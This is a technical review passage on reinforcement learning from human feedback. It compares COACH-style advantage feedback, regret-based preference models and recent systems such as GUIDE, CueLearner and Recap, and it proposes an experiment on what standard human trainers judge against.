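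Like TAMER, the second network assumes that the same state and action always deserve the same rating. Zhang and colleagues mention that people's standards often change during training, but their model has no input that could represent the change.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 adults who had no training in the tasks or the algorithm. After ten minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without human feedback in two maze games, one where the agent finds a treasure and one where it catches an opponent. In a simpler bowling game there was little difference. The number of trainers is an advance, because most earlier studies of real-time feedback, according to Zhang and colleagues, had fewer than ten, often including the designers, which was true of Deep COACH.

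Adding praise to a reward risks creating a positive reward cycle, but the step penalty in the maze games gave some protection. Each step subtracted 1 point and the ratings ran from −1 to 1, so even constant full praise would only cancel the penalty, while reaching the target added 10 points. The same method would lack this protection in a game without a time penalty.

GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER in the maze games, but this version of Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer, while GUIDE also had the game's reward. The study did not test COACH or Deep COACH, so it does not show whether treating the ratings as advantages would have worked better.

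*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reuses the ratings from those 50 people and studies what happens after they leave. It starts from a premise similar to COACH's, that trainers may reward an agent for exploring early on and later penalise the same behaviour because they expect more. To cancel out this drift, the program compares only ratings from the same five-second window. Ten consecutive ratings give 45 pairs. The program treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. A network then learns a reward that agrees with the comparisons.

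The learned reward is still fixed and does not depend on the agent's current skill. That may be an advantage once the trainer has gone, because a reward calibrated to a beginner's performance would be of little use to an agent that has improved.

With ratings from the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, the method outperformed GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. A second version trained a separate model for each person and decided each comparison by a vote across the 50 models. It gave the best results in every game, and in the two maze games it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand.

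Removing the five-second limit made the agents worse, which supports the idea that ratings from different times are hard to compare but doesn't establish why. The trainer's expectations may have risen, their attention may have wandered, or they may have used the scale differently from one minute to the next. To distinguish rising expectations from the other explanations, the researchers would need to check whether ratings of the same behaviour fell as the agent improved.

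In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) ask the trainer how to improve an action, for example "more to the left", instead of asking for a score. They define the correct answer as the direction in which the action value Q rises fastest. This avoids much of the argument about what people compare an action with. The state value V does not depend on the action, so subtracting it from Q to get the advantage leaves the direction unchanged. Trainers should therefore give the same answer whether they think in terms of Q or advantages.

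The method trains a network to predict the trainer's direction for any state and action, then uses those predictions to correct the agent's choices. Its model of feedback does not include the agent's current policy.

Most of the tests used simulated trainers. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 directions reduced the training needed by about a third, and it took five times as many labels marking actions as right or wrong to achieve the same reduction. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, 350 to 500 directions were enough, compared with almost ten times as many right-or-wrong labels. This shows that a direction carries more information than a yes or no. The results are weaker evidence about COACH, because the simulated trainer marked an action as right whenever it was within a fixed angle of the correct one, regardless of how well the robot usually did.

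Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 directions themselves, in under 40 minutes, and used them to train a policy that took a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. In another simulation, they rotated the readings from the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, which cut its success rate from 93% to 72%. A further 500 directions raised it to 82%. But when they moved the robot to a very different building, the same approach did not help, and the success rate went from 68% to 65%.

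**Corrections labelled as improvements.** *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) used Recap, the most ambitious of the recent systems, to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence, which developed Recap, describes part of the process as "coaching it with corrections". A person watches the robot and takes over the controls when it is about to fail.

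Recap uses the advantage, but a program calculates it. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action improves that prediction by more than a set threshold, the program labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate every recorded action given its label. When the robot is deployed, the program always supplies the positive label so that the policy chooses the kind of action that turned out better than expected.

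These advantages do depend on the learner's behaviour. The prediction network learns from human demonstrations and from every version of the policy that has collected data for the task, so its standard rises as the robot improves, with some delay. Before each new round of training, the program updates the network and relabels the robot's own past actions. An action that was better than usual in the first round can therefore lose its positive label in the second. Deep COACH cannot relabel old actions this way because it has no means of getting the trainer's current opinion of them.

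Human corrections are an exception, because Recap labels them all as positive regardless of the prediction network's output and never revises the label. In COACH's terms, this treats the person's contribution as policy-independent. Amin and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that this choice is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. They add that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections are unlikely to improve subtle things such as speed. For example, a slow but safe correction may be much better than what a clumsy robot would have done, but it keeps its positive label even after the robot has become faster than the person who corrected it.

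Recap more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the corrections. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in. In a simpler laundry task, two rounds with no corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to stop folding T-shirts with the collar in the wrong place, and it then succeeded 97% of the time. Training on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts gave worse results than training on all three.

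Recap's developers also tried a policy-gradient method, from the same family as COACH's update, on the same recorded data. They had to keep its changes very small for stability, and it did much worse than learning from labelled actions. Reusing old data is difficult for this kind of update even when the advantages are up to date. Amin and colleagues have not compared ways of labelling the corrections, and they list the labelling scheme among several design choices that need more systematic study.

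## Do people judge against the learner's policy or the best one?

Researchers have also asked people to watch two short clips of an agent and pick the better one, instead of praising or criticising its behaviour. Many systems learn from such choices, including the language models behind chatbots, and their designers have to make an assumption about how people choose.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people judge each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than by adding up its rewards, as is usually assumed. This measure, called the optimal advantage, doesn't change as the learner improves, so their evidence seems to count against COACH.

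### Two models of a choice

Both models give each clip a score and turn the difference into a probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In the summed-reward model, a clip's score is its total reward. In the regret model, the score is the sum of the optimal advantages, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), of the clip's actions, which is the regret with its sign reversed. Under this model, perfect behaviour scores 0 and every mistake lowers the score.

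If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

rewards in the clip + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

Suppose a dog is five steps from a bowl worth 10 points and loses 1 point with each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the bowl, and in the other it takes two steps away and finds a treat worth 1 point.

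| | Towards the bowl | Away, with a treat |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −2 | −1 |
| Best value from the first state | 5 | 5 |
| Best value from the last state | 7 | 3 |
| Summed optimal advantage | 0 | −3 |

The summed-reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the clip with the treat, while the regret model predicts a 95% chance that they will prefer the other clip.

Knox and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to prefer regret, though it isn't evidence that people actually choose by regret. They proved that unlimited choices based on regret contain enough information to recover the best policies, but that choices based on summed reward sometimes don't. Someone who judges only by reward will prefer a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, and no ticket to a losing one, whatever the odds, so their choices can't show whether buying a ticket was sensible.

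### The delivery-van study

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step also had a small cost that depended on the road surface and on any coins or roadblocks. After driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

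The researchers kept 50 of the 143 people who took part. They removed 58 for poor answers to a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The remaining participants gave 1,812 preferences.

The table shows how well each model predicted choices that the researchers held back for testing. The loss is lower when a model gives more probability to what people chose, and the last column converts the loss into roughly the probability the model typically gave to those choices.

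| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Mix with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted choices better than summed reward, though neither predicted them very well. The fitted mix used the same three quantities as the regret score, but with weights estimated from the data. Summed reward achieved about half of the mix's improvement over guessing, and regret about five-sixths. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict different choices, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs.

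The fitted weights differ from the regret model mainly in how much the first state counts. If the rewards in the clip have a weight of 1, regret requires a weight of 1 for the value of the last state and −1 for the value of the first. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53. Participants counted the value of the last state almost in full but subtracted only about half the value of the first, so a van that began in a good position got some credit for starting there.

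This study had no learner, so it could not have found that people judge against a learner's current policy. The researchers listed every possible three-step sequence and sampled pairs from the list. Their result shows that people consider what could happen after a clip ends, but not whether people who had watched a particular learner would imagine the best possible future or the one that learner was likely to have.

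Many comparisons could not show which standard people use, even with a learner present. If the dog behaves well after the fork in the garden, the short path scores 6 points higher than the detour under both standards, so both predict the same choice.

### When a program mistakes an advantage for a reward

Most systems that learn from preferences still assume that people choose between clips by summed reward. They give each step a number so that the clips' totals predict people's choices, and they treat that number as a reward. In a 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people choose by regret instead. In that case, the number is an estimate of the optimal advantage.

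An agent that maximises the exact optimal advantage still learns the right behaviour, because only optimal behaviour achieves the highest possible total, which is zero. The agent can also learn faster, because each step's advantage already shows whether that step was a mistake. In simulations, Q-learning needed less experience when trained on the learned advantages than on the true rewards.

The danger comes from errors in the estimate. Adding 1 to the score of every step adds 3 to every three-step clip's total, so comparing clips of equal length can't reveal the extra point. But that point can create a positive reward cycle, in which the dog earns more by walking in circles than by reaching its bowl. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it would do better to continue.

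Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, using preferences that a program generated from regret. They compared an agent that maximised its long-term total score with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict the better agent from the sign of the best loop's total score and whether the correct behaviour was to finish the task.

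A partial remedy is to include clips in which the task ends early, with zeros for the remaining steps. Adding a point to each real step then changes the clips' totals by different amounts, so the preferences contain some information about the added point. In the simulations, this moved the best action's score closer to zero in most states, but it didn't reach zero.

Maximising the long-term total would also work if people had judged against some other policy, as long as it was the same one throughout. When we add up the exact discounted advantages along a complete path, the values of the intermediate states cancel. On average, this leaves the path's true return minus the value of the starting state, which is the same for every path from there. So an agent could learn the best route even from scores that compared each action with a novice's behaviour. An agent that just takes the highest-scoring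 action, however, needs scores based on the best policy, because a novice's advantages can favour the wrong action.

The weights from the delivery study, however, can produce a positive score for standing still. Suppose the dog stands still for one step next to the bowl, where the best value is 9. The exact score for that step is −1 + 9 − 9 = −1, but with the fitted weights it is −1 + 0.94 × 9 − 0.53 × 9 = 2.7. If people judged the dog as they judged the van, an agent that treated these scores as rewards might wait beside the bowl forever.

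*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) concerns errors of this kind, in which a learned reward mixes what people want with what merely helps them get it. Its choice model comes from Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). The model adds the rewards in a clip to the value that the person expects afterwards, and does not subtract the value of the starting state. The person's expectations can be wrong and need not match either the best policy or the learner's. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can still infer the person's goals if it models the person's choices this way.

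The 2023 paper also reinterprets how companies fine-tune chatbots. The standard method learns a reward for each reply and then treats the reply as if nothing followed it, although the conversation usually continues. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes sense if the learned number is an optimal advantage, because the reply with the highest optimal advantage is the best one for the whole conversation.

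### Keeping track of who made the clip

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) turned the regret model into a simpler algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the policy directly, without learning a reward, so that actions in preferred clips become more likely than actions in rejected ones. This works because, in reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, an action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this method.

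In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that the method treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. They distinguish the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, from what they call negative regret, Qπ − V*, where Qπ is the action value under the policy that made the clip. Negative regret accounts for what this particular agent will do next, but still compares the result with the best policy.

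The difference matters for the dog that usually takes the detour. When this dog takes the short path, it always wanders off into the flowers, so the short path is worth only 2. The table omits the randomness bonus in Cho and colleagues' method.

| Score | Flowers | Detour | Short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage under the dog's policy, Qπ − Vπ | −3.70 | 0.30 | −1.70 |
| Negative regret, Qπ − V* | −10 | −6 | −8 |
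| Optimal advantage, Q* − V* | −10 | −6 | 0 |

Someone judging by negative regret would prefer the detour to this dog's turn onto the short path. A program with no information about which dog was in the clip could wrongly rate the detour as the better route for any dog.

Cho and colleagues therefore store the policy with each clip and correct for how it differs from the policy they are training. They tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with clips from two policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, their method succeeded about 66% of the time on average, compared with 40% for Contrastive Preference Learning and 58% for a method that learned a reward first. When the policy was unknown, they assumed it always took the recorded actions. This worked nearly as well when the clips came from a single source, but much worse when they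 came from several.

In the main tests, a trained program supplied all the preferences by estimating regret. The results show that recording the policy helps if preferences depend on regret, but they can't show whether people's preferences depend on regret.

Two papers from 2026 differ on the reference point. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* assumes that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine, and its method also accounts for the behaviour that produced the answer. *SP3O* is closer to COACH. Its model uses a form of the action value and assumes only that the person understands what follows from the policy they are evaluating, not what the best policy would achieve.

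The first two rows of the table differ by 6.30 in every column, which is the table's most important feature for basic COACH. COACH's average update ignores a constant offset, so it would learn the same thing from negative regret as from the advantage it was designed for. Using the optimal advantage as feedback would change what it learns, because the optimal advantage favours the short path.

### How the question changes the answer

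People can also learn to use a different standard. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices follow either summed reward or regret. They again used a delivery game, and in one experiment also tested people in a new game set in space. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, both for people the researchers had tried to influence towards that model and for people they hadn't tried to influence.

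| What the researchers did | Summed reward: left alone | Summed reward: influenced | Regret: left alone | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Taught people to use the score | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Taught them, then changed the game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changed only the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

In all four experiments, regret predicted the choices of people the researchers did not try to influence better than summed reward did. People also found regret a more sensible rule. Those who had learned to judge by the best final score still possible rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who had learned to judge by the score so far. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten.

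Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised the summed-reward model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making barely changed the regret model's accuracy, perhaps because people were already judging that way.

If one sentence can change the standard people judge by, the labels in the dog experiment may have changed it too, by encouraging people to compare the dog's behavior with its past behavior. In the delivery studies, people learned the rewards and got to drive, which encourages them to compare the learner's route with the best one.

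Like the earlier experiment, these are limited because participants weren't watching a learner with habits of its own. The two clips in each pair also began in the same state, so anything a person subtracted for the starting position cancelled out. The results are good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but they don't show what, if anything, people subtract for the starting position.

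### An experiment that could decide

The evidence that people judge against the best policy comes from their choices between clips and their agreement with the rule. That standard would also explain why people in the dog experiment criticised a detour that their dog had always taken. But it can't explain praise by itself, and adding a fixed amount of encouragement wouldn't explain why feedback on the same step changed with the dog's history. That change is the best evidence that people judge against the learner's current policy.

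The two lines of research could both be right, because a trainer's standard includes both the future they imagine after the action and the baseline they subtract from it. A trainer might imagine the best future when ranking the routes, yet give more or less favorable feedback overall depending on how the dog usually behaves. The dog experiment tested only whether the baseline depends on the dog's history, and the studies of clips tested whether people imagine a future at all.

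An experiment could test both parts by separately varying what a dog usually does at the fork and whether it can follow the short path to the end. Participants would first watch the dog, then give feedback on the detour and choose between clips that stop just after each turn. The second column of this table uses the novice and expert dogs from the garden, which both behave well after the fork.

| Future the trainer imagines, and level they subtract | Feedback on the detour: novice / expert | Preferred turn if the dog wanders off the short path |
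|---|---|---|
| The dog's future, the dog's usual level | 3.48 / −5.84 | Detour |
| The dog's future, the best level | −6 / −6 | Detour |
| The best future, the dog's usual level | 3.48 / −5.84 | Short path |
| The best future, the best level | −6 / −6 | Short path |

Only the last column matters for basic COACH. If people chose the detour for the wandering dog, their feedback could meet the condition for convergence even if they never praised anything. If they chose the short path, the convergence result would not cover their feedback, though COACH might still learn from it. The level of feedback would matter more for versions with long eligibility traces.

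People who compare clips aren't teaching anyone, and that alone might explain why the two kinds of study seem to disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training a system, sometimes to teach it a norm they didn't follow themselves. A teacher might praise the wandering dog for turning onto the short path because the dog has to go that way to learn the rest, while an observer might call the same turn a mistake. To test this, the researchers should tell half the participants that the dog is learning from their answers.

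Participants should also predict where the dog will go after each turn. Otherwise, people who hadn't noticed that the dog wanders off the short path would seem to be judging by the best policy.
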